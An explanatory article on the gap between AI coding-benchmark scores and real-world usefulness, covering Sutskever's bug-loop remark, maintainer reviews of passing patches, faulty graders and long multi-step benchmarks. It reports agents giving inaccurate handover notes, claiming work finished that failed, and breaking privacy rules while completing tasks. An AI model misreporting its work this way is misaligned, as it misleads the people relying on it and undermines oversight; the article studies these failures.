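# Why AI models that score well on benchmarks still loop and fail at real tasks

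## What was claimed in November 2025, and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, including computer code. Developers compare these models using benchmarks (also called evaluations, or evals), which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. During 2025, scores on hard benchmarks rose quickly, but models that solved difficult test problems still made elementary mistakes in ordinary work. A much-discussed statement of this puzzle appeared on 25 November 2025 in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and then founded the research company Safe Superintelligence.

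Sutskever's example comes from "vibe coding", in which a user describes the software they want in ordinary language and a model writes the code. The user finds a bug and asks for a fix, and the model agrees profusely but introduces a second bug. When the user points that out, the model agrees just as profusely and brings back the first. Sutskever said a user can go back and forth between the two bugs, and asked how that was possible. He answered "I'm not sure", but said it suggests that "something strange is going on".

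In programming, a regression is a change that breaks something that worked before. People cause regressions too, but they seldom restore a bug they removed a few minutes earlier. Sutskever's story is an illustration, not a test result. He introduced it with "let's say" and gave no model, program or frequency. Patel likes his transcripts reworded to read like essays, so the printed wording may not be exact. Many people who have coded with a model will recognise the pattern, but we can't infer from that how often it occurs.

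### Three gaps in one question

The discussion of the two bugs grew out of Patel's remark that the models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Within a few sentences, Sutskever moved to the high scores on hard evals, then to "amazing things" alongside needless repetition, and a little later to a "disconnect between eval performance and actual real-world performance". These are different gaps, and any one could exist without the others.

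Economic impact here means effects on revenue, productivity and jobs. It could lag far behind benchmark scores even if the models were flawless, because firms take time to buy a new tool, trust it and reorganize their work around it. Sutskever expected strong economic forces to spread AI through the economy. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the direct impact had so far been smaller than the models' intelligence implied, but said to give it time.

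Even leaving the economy aside, there is a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real tasks. A model that solves 80% of the problems in a coding benchmark might not solve about 80% of the comparable problems a working programmer would give it. Researchers can measure this directly by giving the model real work and asking the people who normally do that work whether they would accept the result.

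An average score cannot reveal the strange contrast between brilliant results and elementary errors. A model that scores 80% on a benchmark might have failed the hardest fifth of the problems, as a capable person would, or it might have failed scattered easy problems while solving the hardest ones. The second pattern is usually called "jaggedness", and The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) put it at the centre of its account of the interview. The two-bug exchange is an example of jaggedness, but it is at most a hint about real tasks in general and has no direct bearing on the economy.

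### The terms, on one small task

Suppose a function in a hotel's booking program counts the nights of a stay by subtracting the arrival date's day of the month from the departure date's. It correctly gives 3 nights for a stay from 10 to 13 March, but it gives minus 28 for a stay from 30 January to 2 February, so somebody has to repair it.

An **agent** is a language model that acts in steps through tools. To fix a bug, for example, it opens the file, edits the function, runs the program, reads the output, and continues until it declares the task done. A plain chatbot would print the corrected code and leave the user to apply and test it. An agent's **trajectory** is the full record of its steps and their results.

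The **grader** decides whether the repair succeeded. Here it might be a short program that runs the function on twenty pairs of dates and checks the answers; for other tasks it might be a person or another model. A grader checks only what its maker thought of, so if none of the twenty stays runs over New Year, a function that fails at New Year will pass. A grader can also reject a legitimate solution. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) gives an example from a benchmark in which the model plays an airline's service agent. A customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, which the rules forbade, and the benchmark's correct answer was to refuse. The model found that the rules did allow an upgrade to a better cabin, and that flights could be changed on tickets in that cabin. The benchmark counted this solution as a failure.

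The hotel task and a few hundred others would form a **benchmark**, with fixed graders and the share of tasks solved as the score. The score is informative only if the tasks are new to the model. If the hotel task and its solution were on a web page in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a pass might show recall rather than skill.

In **pre-training**, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. The text includes many date functions, complaints about date functions and discussions of leap years, though nobody selected them for their relevance to hotels. Sutskever saw two main strengths in pre-training. The data is plentiful, and nobody has to think hard about which data to include. He described the data as the whole world "as projected by people onto text".

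In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, the model attempts the hotel task many times, a program checks each result, and the training procedure makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Sutskever stresses how coarse the training signal is. A model may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of actions before it produces a solution, and the solution's single score is then used as the training signal for every action in the trajectory. In this simple form of the method, the model learns nothing from an attempt until the attempt is over.

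To practise at scale, the model needs the task in a reusable package called a **training environment**, which contains a copy of the booking program, the tools to edit and run it, and the grader. Patel (2025) says in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a whole supply chain of companies builds these environments for skills such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Mechanize is one such company. In its staff discussion *How bad data teaches models to write*, the engineer Stephen Yang describes evals, benchmarks and training environments as ways to measure a model's performance at a task. The hotel task could serve as any of them, depending on whether its score is published in a table or used to train the model.

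**Generalization** is success on tasks that differ from those in training. An agent that has practised on hotel nights might also do well with car hire charged by the hour, when the clocks change during the rental, or with a payroll program in another programming language. It might even notice that the guest who complained about "wrong nights" had misread the invoice, and that the function needs no repair. Each of these is further than the last from the training distribution, which is the range of tasks and situations the model trained on, weighted by how often each occurred. A model generalizes badly if its skill drops soon after it leaves that range.

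### Sutskever's explanations

Sutskever gave two possible explanations without insisting on either. The one he called "more whimsical" is that reinforcement learning makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". He said it also makes them a little too unaware, though aware in some other ways, and that as a result they cannot do basic things. In the example of the two bugs, this would mean that the model works on the current complaint and neglects everything else, including the repair it has just made. Sutskever did not describe a mechanism or cite an experiment.

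Sutskever's other explanation is that companies may inadvertently be choosing reinforcement learning environments to suit the evals. Pre-training used all the available data, so nobody had to choose what to include, but the variety of possible reinforcement learning environments is enormous. He hears that all the companies have teams that produce new environments and add them to the training mix. He suspects that evals influence what these teams build because people want the numbers to look great on release day and ask which training would help.

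This can happen without cheating. A team that has seen the hotel task in a benchmark can build five hundred similar repair jobs for training, each with a short bug report, a small program and an automatic test, without copying the task itself. Patel commented that the real reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, is done by the human researchers. (The Decoder attached the phrase to Sutskever's account, but Patel used it.) Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, has made a similar complaint.

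Sutskever combined this point about practice with a second premise, that the models' generalization is inadequate, and said the combination "has the potential to explain a lot of what we are seeing". The argument needs both premises. If models generalized well, training on five hundred benchmark-like repair jobs would still produce a good programmer, and a high score would remain a fair guide to real work. Weak generalization would hardly show if the environments covered all of programming in realistic proportions. Patel suggested a remedy for each problem. One is to widen the suite of environments until it also rewards taste and judgement. The other is to find a way of training in which practice in one environment improves performance in others. Sutskever answered by comparing two students, one of whom has drilled for programming contests for 10,000 hours, and later in the interview he called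 the models' weaker generalization the most fundamental issue.

He also said that the disconnect between evals and real-world performance is something "we don't today even understand", including what people mean by it. The explanations are conjectures about a gap he did not claim to have measured.

There is some reason to doubt that eval-inspired training fully explains the gap between benchmark scores and general usefulness. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* that AIs are less useful than their benchmarks suggest even at companies that do little to target benchmarks. If he is right, the gap persists where its supposed cause is weak. He offered no figures, however, and a company that never targets a benchmark may still favour tasks that a program can grade. Almost a year later, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), of the research institute Epoch AI, which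 tracks AI progress, listed training to the benchmark as only one of several causes in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They added that benchmark makers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and often calibrate them to tell new models from old ones rather than to compare models with human workers. Both practices could contribute to the gap even if nothing were wrong with the training.

By 28 November, The Decoder reported, Sutskever had written on X that scaling up the current technology would keep delivering improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He did not claim that progress was about to stop, though some of the coverage suggested it. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics* placed the interview within rising scepticism among researchers.

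### The models of 2025 and of 2026

Sutskever named no model, so his claim has to be read against the models people were using in late 2025, three of which were new that month. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reports that Gemini 3 solved 76.2% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks coding agents to resolve reported problems in open-source software. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) gives scores of 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also gave Opus 4.5 the two-hour take-home exam it sets for applicants to its performance engineering team, and the model scored higher than any human candidate ever had. Anthropic noted that the exam doesn't test collaboration, communication or the instincts that develop over years. These are the "pretty hard evals" in Sutskever's complaint. Opus 4.5 came out the same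 week as the interview, so the failures he had seen must have come at least partly from earlier models.

Much stronger models exist in December 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model, released on 9 November, that formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A failure that was common in November 2025 may be rare by now, so the claim needs testing against both the models of that time and the present ones.

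AI models are still commonly described as uneven. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI of human breadth), as reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks but did badly at software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though these were the top two models on Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

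## How far benchmark scores overstate usable work

Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that it could do 80.9% of ordinary programming jobs. Following one task from the original bug report to its part in the final score shows why.

### From a bug report to a percentage

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects. Suppose the hotel's booking program were one of those projects, and a user reported that a stay over the end of a month came out with a negative length. A programmer submitted a patch (a set of code changes), along with tests that failed before the repair and passed after it. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the program, merged the patch. The benchmark task starts with the program as it was before the repair. The agent gets the user's report but not the tests. When it finishes, a script runs those tests on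 its patch, along with older tests that check whether the patch broke anything that used to work. The attempt passes if all the tests succeed, and the score is the share of tasks the agent passes.

In SWE-bench Verified, the agent starts from a clearer report than many that working programmers receive. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and discarded those with vague descriptions or badly scoped tests, which left 500. This filtering makes the benchmark fairer, but it also removes the work of finding out what the requester wants.

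Real requests are also more varied than benchmark tasks. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with agents in JetBrains programming tools, and studied the one-third that had at least three user messages. Within a session, the engineers switched between asking questions about the code, planning, reviewing and reorganizing. When Titov had agents solve 700 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in several steps, the cost roughly doubled but the share solved showed no stable change, so agents don't necessarily do worse in such sessions.

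Each SWE-bench task also stays within one repository, the store that holds a project's code. Companies often spread a product over several repositories, so a change in one requires matching changes in the others. Sun (2026), in *CrossSWE*, collected 171 real changes of this kind and checked that editing only some of the repositories was not enough. The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded on 58.48% of them in a single attempt, and the most common failure was inconsistency between repositories. On the 120 similar tasks in *WideSWE* (2026), the best of seven configurations succeeded on 42.50%. These tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the number of repositories may not explain the whole difference from SWE-bench.

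A patch can also work and still be unwanted. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineers' judgement, Claude Opus 5.5 built a system for splitting donations, with 267 passing tests, even though the program already had that feature. A good engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what the user needed. Claude Fable 5.2 came first on this benchmark, passing 52.2% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1%. With only 60 tasks, a score near 50% could be off by 7 to 13 points in either direction.

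The final percentage gives every task the same weight, though many are small. In a sample covering 95 of the 500 tasks, the human repairs changed about 17 lines on average. Nobody reads the agent's code before it counts as a success. Some successes may also come from memory, since the original repairs are public.

Measurement researchers would call this a question of construct validity, that is, whether a test measures what people take it to measure. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that AI tests should measure utility, which it defines as the change in a person's measured capabilities, such as the quality of their decisions, from before using a system to after. A test of the model alone can't measure that, however good its tasks are. To show that the problem is widespread, the paper collects 28 cases of systems that did well in testing and disappointed in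 use. One is a hospital tool that missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. The cases mix old and new systems and several kinds of software, so they show that good test results can mislead, but not how far a coding score misleads about today's agents.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measured part of the gap in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects behind SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks and decided whether they would merge each one. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

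The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. In the main comparison, they reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. That could understate the models' performance if good patches often failed the tests, so the maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one of those tasks.

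Reviewers are picky and inconsistent about human-written code too, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68%. METR treated this as the highest rate an agent could reasonably reach and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, which sets human work at 100, maintainer approval averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. For these models and projects, an automated score of 60% corresponded roughly to an adjusted approval rate in the mid-thirties.

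METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others solved the reported problem but broke something else, and others didn't solve it, even though every test had passed. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't solve the reported problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

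It is much less clear whether the gap was widening. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer approval, but with a standard error of 5.5, this could easily be chance. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a widening gap. In scikit-learn, the trend was toward a narrower gap.

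METR said it was not claiming a fundamental limit on what the models could do. The agents had no chance to revise their patches after objections, as human contributors normally do, and METR thought that better prompting might well remove many of the complaints about style and conventions. The conditions were also a little artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, though METR told them the patches had passed tests. The maintainers also didn't count missing tests against the patches, which favoured the agents.

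The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the result applies to the kind of agent people were using when Sutskever made his remark. The 24-point gap can't be assumed to hold for a model released in November 2026. Repeating the study for each new model would take skilled people many hours, and models are poor substitutes for the maintainers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong work it reviewed.

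Another option is to write the maintainers' objections into the grader. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) does this for 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. The median request is only 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. An agent can earn partial credit, subject to conditions that represent a maintainer's reasons for refusing to merge a change. Nearly half the tasks also include trial patches, some lazy or deliberately deceptive, to check that the grader scores them correctly.

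Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap too small to show which is better. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. But Pigott chose the tasks because current models found them difficult, so 67.3%, like the earlier 80.9%, is not an estimate of success on ordinary work.

### Faulty tests push scores in both directions

So far the tests have looked too lenient, but they can also be too harsh, and sometimes they are wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had earlier urged other developers to switch to. The benchmark's 731 public tasks are longer and harder than those of SWE-bench Verified.

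An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had agents examine each one inside its repository, where they could run the tests and study failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

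Most of the defects cause good work to fail, which makes the score too low. Overly strict tests check for details that the task description never mentions. In the hotel example, they might call a helper function by the name the original programmer chose, so an equally good repair that uses another name fails. A task description can also omit a requirement that the hidden tests enforce, such as what to do when a guest arrives and leaves on the same day, or suggest the wrong behaviour.

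Low-coverage tests inflate scores instead, because they pass faulty work such as the hotel repair that fails only at New Year. Low coverage was the problem the engineers chose most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review, so weak tests were a minority of the defects by either count.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the second figure is hard to reconcile with the audit. An agent that solved every sound task and passed every task with weak tests would score about 77% by the agent-led count and 75% by the engineers' count. At least a few of the passes must therefore have come on tasks whose defects should have made a correct solution fail. The agents may have guessed unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or some of the defects may be milder than the word "broken" implies. The published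 solutions may also be in the training data, in which case the score overstates what agents can do, even though most of the known faults lower it.

Graders outside programming make similar mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) re-examined 150 recorded attempts, marked as failures by five benchmarks, in which agents operated websites and desktop programs. In 10.7% of cases the agent had completed the task but the grader had rejected it, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. One task required the agent to read a laptop's battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

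If an agent scored 60% and this error rate applied to its failures, about 6 of the missing 40 points would be due to errors in the benchmark. But the rate varied from none of 24 failures on one office-workflow benchmark to more than a fifth of failures on two others. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they don't know how many recorded successes were false.

### Tests closer to whole jobs

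By late 2026 the best models were scoring so high on the familiar coding benchmarks that the scores hardly separated them, as *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes. Several new benchmarks come closer to testing whole jobs. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes one in which an agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what matters. The agent has eight hours and a handoff note of about 200 words. The requirements are scattered among an average of about six colleagues, as well as documents, chat histories and old change requests that sometimes conflict. The agent has to find the requirements, resolve the contradictions, write and test the code, and hand over the result with a note on what it has done.

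There are 101 such assignments, each in a different real repository. On average, the reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files, compared with about 17 lines for a typical repair in METR's sample.

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

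Much of the gap between 63% and 8% arises because an assignment counts as complete only if it passes every test. If a job has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). To have the same chance of completing a longer job, the agent must be more reliable on each requirement.

Strict counting can't be the only problem, though. In an experiment by Xuan, GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements in writing at the start. Its test score rose to almost 79%, but it completed exactly as many assignments as before. If each assignment had consisted of five or six independent parts, which would roughly account for the original 8% completion rate, the higher score should have raised completion to between 24% and 31%. The failures were evidently not independent. The additional passes came in assignments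 where something else still failed, and almost every assignment included something the agent couldn't do even when it knew what was required.

*SWE-Residual* (2026), which used a different benchmark, examined 165 incomplete states in which agents had left programming tasks. In 88 of them, only one to three tests still failed. A task scored zero under strict counting can therefore be nearly complete. But the last failing test may be the hardest part of the job, so the number of failing tests is a poor guide to how much work remains.

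The same loss appears in many other kinds of task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agents' failures and concludes that skill at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success at the whole. In its starkest example, a 2024 test of travel planning, GPT-4 often satisfied a single condition, such as the budget, but only 0.6% of its itineraries satisfied all the conditions at once. Later systems that combined stronger models with an outside program to check the plans reached about 65%, so the loss can be reduced. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a recent test by the payments company Stripe, in which coding agents scored 78.1% on average but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

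In the simulated company, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it did not always follow up. Colleagues asked it to wait 450 times, and in 153 of those cases it never went back to them. Among the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56% involved one that the model knew about but had not implemented properly. In 49 runs, it stopped with part of the assignment unfinished.

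The handover notes were also unreliable. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests. In ordinary use, many of these would become silent misses, meaning wrong work that an agent reports as finished and nobody flags. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents asked to build other agents also delivered programs that looked complete but did not work, and reported successes that their own records contradicted.

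These numbers call for caution. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, generates the colleagues' replies in the simulated company, and real colleagues might answer more helpfully or less helpfully. The close analysis covers only Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra classified its behaviour.

Office and household tasks avoid some of the peculiarities of programming. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) derived the 100 tasks in *ShellBench* from more than 10 million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants. A typical task combines a 43-word request with a workspace of 188 files, such as emails, receipts, calendars and spreadsheets, some of which are out of date or misleading. In November 2026 they ran 12 models in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes action), for a total of 53,100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2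 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%.

Here too, an attempt must meet every criterion to pass. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that all the guests at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. One candidate is closed for a private party, a fact found only in an email, and another has a table free at the wrong branch. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed solely because the agent did not name the files that supported its statements about budget and timing. The user had asked for those files, so the criterion is fair, but a correct choice with an incomplete explanation received the same grade as choosing a closed restaurant.

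Rubio-Licht's *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (2026) reports that such omissions made up 51% of all failures across the benchmark, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the missing information. Some otherwise correct answers had more serious faults. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that 2,589 of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness requirement, about one in ten, broke a safety rule. In a clinic task, for example, the agent can use a private calendar entry to pick an appointment but must not disclose the entry in its reply.

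A single percentage also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Benchmark results usually give pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, while pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48.8% in all three. If every task had been equally hard and each attempt independent, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%. Instead, the model completed about half the tasks every time, failed about a quarter every time, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter. A user who tries one of the mixed-result tasks three times will probably get at least one good answer, but still has to recognise it.

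The 62.5% and 48.8% figures don't measure the share of everyday requests that a good assistant now handles, because the reviewers considered difficulty when they selected the tasks. They used trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, and probably kept few tasks that every model could do easily. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts. Hong's trial at Epoch AI, which no model passed, came closer to how an employer would judge the work, but it covered only one small research institute.

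### Measurement error, stricter standards and failure at the task

For the small repairs in METR's study, part of the gap between benchmark scores and usable work comes from error in the maintainers' judgments. The raw difference between tests and maintainers was about 35 points, but about 11 of those, a little under a third, disappear after adjusting for maintainers' rejection of human patches that their own projects had merged. Most of the faults that OpenAI and Dong and colleagues found in benchmarks push scores down, so fixing them would widen the gap. The exceptions, which raise scores, are weak tests, in 4% to 9% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, and any solutions that models had memorized.

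The other 24 points in METR's study cover both clumsy patches that work but fall short of maintainers' stricter standard and patches that pass the tests but leave the bug in place. An agent might fix the clumsy ones after one round of comments. The proportions differed between models and shifted towards the milder complaints as the Claude models improved, so a fixed split would be misleading. In the restaurant task, the stricter standard accounts for nearly all of the gap, since agents picked the wrong place in only 9 of 531 attempts.

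Failure at the task itself accounts for much more of the shortfall in the long assignments of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra failed 37% of the tests in the simulated company. Giving it the full requirements in writing removed about 16 percentage points of that, and the other 21 were mistakes on requirements it had been given. It passed 63% of the tests but only 8% of the assignments. That gap comes from how the results are counted, but it matters to anyone who needs the whole job done, because somebody then has to find the faults. The handover notes are little help with that, since Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished when 255 of them were not.

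## How a coding agent brings back a bug it had fixed

An agent can bring back an old bug even in a very simple program. Suppose the hotel's night-counting function now subtracts complete dates, so it handles the end of a month correctly. The hotel also requires that (A) a guest who arrives and leaves on the same day pays for one night, and (B) a guest who stays from 10 to 13 March pays for three.

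The function satisfies B but gives a day guest zero nights. The user reports this, and the agent adds one to the result. Day guests now pay for one night, but the guest who stayed from 10 to 13 March is billed for four nights. The user reports the wrong bill, the agent removes the extra night, and day guests are charged nothing again.

| Version of the function | Same-day stay (should be 1) | 10 to 13 March (should be 3) |
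|---|---|---|
| Original: departure minus arrival | 0 | 3 |
| Patch 1: departure minus arrival, plus 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Patch 2: departure minus arrival | 0 | 3 |
| Patch 3: departure minus arrival, but at least 1 | 1 | 3 |

Patch 3 satisfies both requirements and is hardly longer than the others. The agent could miss it because, in each round, nobody checked anything but the current complaint. Adding 1 settles the complaint about day guests, and removing it settles the complaint about the March bill. Patch 2 is identical to the original function, so the user's next complaint will be the first one again. If the agent responds as before, the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

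A programmer who had just added the one would probably remember why. In a continuing chat, the agent has the same information, because the first complaint is still in the text it receives. But nothing in the exchange makes it test the new code on a day guest.

A single test can stop the agent from bringing back the first bug. Suppose someone adds a test after patch 1 that checks that a same-day stay counts as one night. Patch 2 would then fix the March bill but fail the test, so the agent would have to look for a patch that fixes the bill and passes the test. The test supplies requirement A and the user's complaint supplies requirement B, so no second test is needed yet. This works only if the agent runs the test and doesn't change or delete it. The test also covers only same-day stays, so a later patch could still bring back the month-end bug.

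In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tried a related remedy with a small open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They gave the agent a list of the existing tests related to each source file and told it to run the relevant ones. The share of previously passing tests that its patches broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. A general instruction to write tests first, without the list, raised the share to 9.94%.

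The agent broke 407 fewer tests with the list, but two tasks account for 390 of them, since one bad patch can break hundreds of tests. In one of those tasks, the agent with the list submitted no patch at all. The share of patches that broke at least one test was 30% without the list and 33% with it. The list may have prevented some of the worst damage, but the experiment doesn't show that it made regressions less common.

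### Twenty requests on the same code

In the hotel example, each patch builds on the code the previous patch left. Single-task benchmarks never test this. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, an Amazon study from November 2026, gave agents long sequences of requests instead.

The researchers built BOBA-Bench from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They divided each history into steps in which the project's developers had changed both the code and its tests. For each step, a model wrote a request based on the tests, without seeing the developers' code. Models from three AI developers then reviewed the request until all three accepted the same wording. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. The project developers' own changes pass every test in every chain, so each chain has a known solution. Most of the projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code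 at the start of the first chain.

An agent receives each request in a fresh conversation, along with the code left from the previous request. It can edit the code, run it and write tests, and it decides when it has finished. Hidden tests then check the new request and the behaviour that earlier requests established. A submission that fails the new request's tests counts as a silent miss, and one that breaks a previously passing test counts as a regression. The agent never receives the hidden test results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests passed.

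Ten models, all released between May and September 2026, made eight attempts at each chain. A chain counts as complete if all the tests pass at the end, even if something broke along the way and the agent repaired it.

| Model | Requests completed within chains (%) | Chains completed (%) | Attempts with a regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 28.1 |
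| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2 | 53.2 | 35.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2 | 51.5 | 40.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 30.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9 | 51.1 | 30.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

On average, the agents completed about 95% of individual requests but only 51% of chains. Small error rates compound over twenty requests, so the completion rate for chains was bound to be lower. The average drops to 39% if every request must also succeed at its own step, with no regression at any point.

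Agents complete about 95% of requests when they start from code known to be correct. The table's 66% to 84% covers every request in a chain, including those that start from code the agent has already broken. Every test passed after 73% of all requests. Something new failed in 8.6%, and in another 18.3% the only failures were older faults. Each model's figure in the table is within two percentage points of its share of requests after which every test passed. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from old faults that nobody had repaired, rather than from new mistakes.

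Regressions occurred in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. They made up 44% of the first failures in a chain, and 85% of those regressions broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had usually damaged behaviour it had built itself, typically about three requests earlier. In 38.5% of first failures, all the new request's tests passed and only older behaviour broke. A grader that tested only the latest request would have accepted the work in these cases, including Patch 2 in the hotel example.

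Some failures come from the tests rather than the agent. A model that reran disputed cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failed requests, about one in six, to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

### Two reversals in detail

The researchers traced two regressions step by step, chosen for clarity rather than at random. One concerns cleo, a library for building command-line programs. GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to add three decorators, which are labels that a programmer attaches to a function, here to make it available as a command. Two of the decorators also had to work on their own. The model implemented this correctly.

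The next request was for the labels to work in combination. Starting in a fresh conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project's history for existing behaviour to preserve. It found that the labels had been added only in the latest change and concluded that there was nothing to preserve, although it had made that change itself. It rewrote the labels so that the combination worked, but a label used alone no longer registered a command. Five of the other models satisfied both requirements on their first attempts, so current models can write a patch like patch 3. However, Opus 4.8 made the same mistake in all eight of its attempts, which is hard to attribute to chance.

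The other case shows that a test can cause a reversal as well as prevent one. One request for lkml, a small program that writes structured text, specified an output format with no colon after names. Fable 5 implemented it. Two requests later, while adding an unrelated feature, it ran the project's visible tests and found two that failed because they still required the colon. The developers had updated those tests, but only in the hidden set. Fable 5 recognised that the failures predated its current work, put the colon back anyway, and reported that all 87 tests passed. By the end of the seventh request, the colon was gone again.

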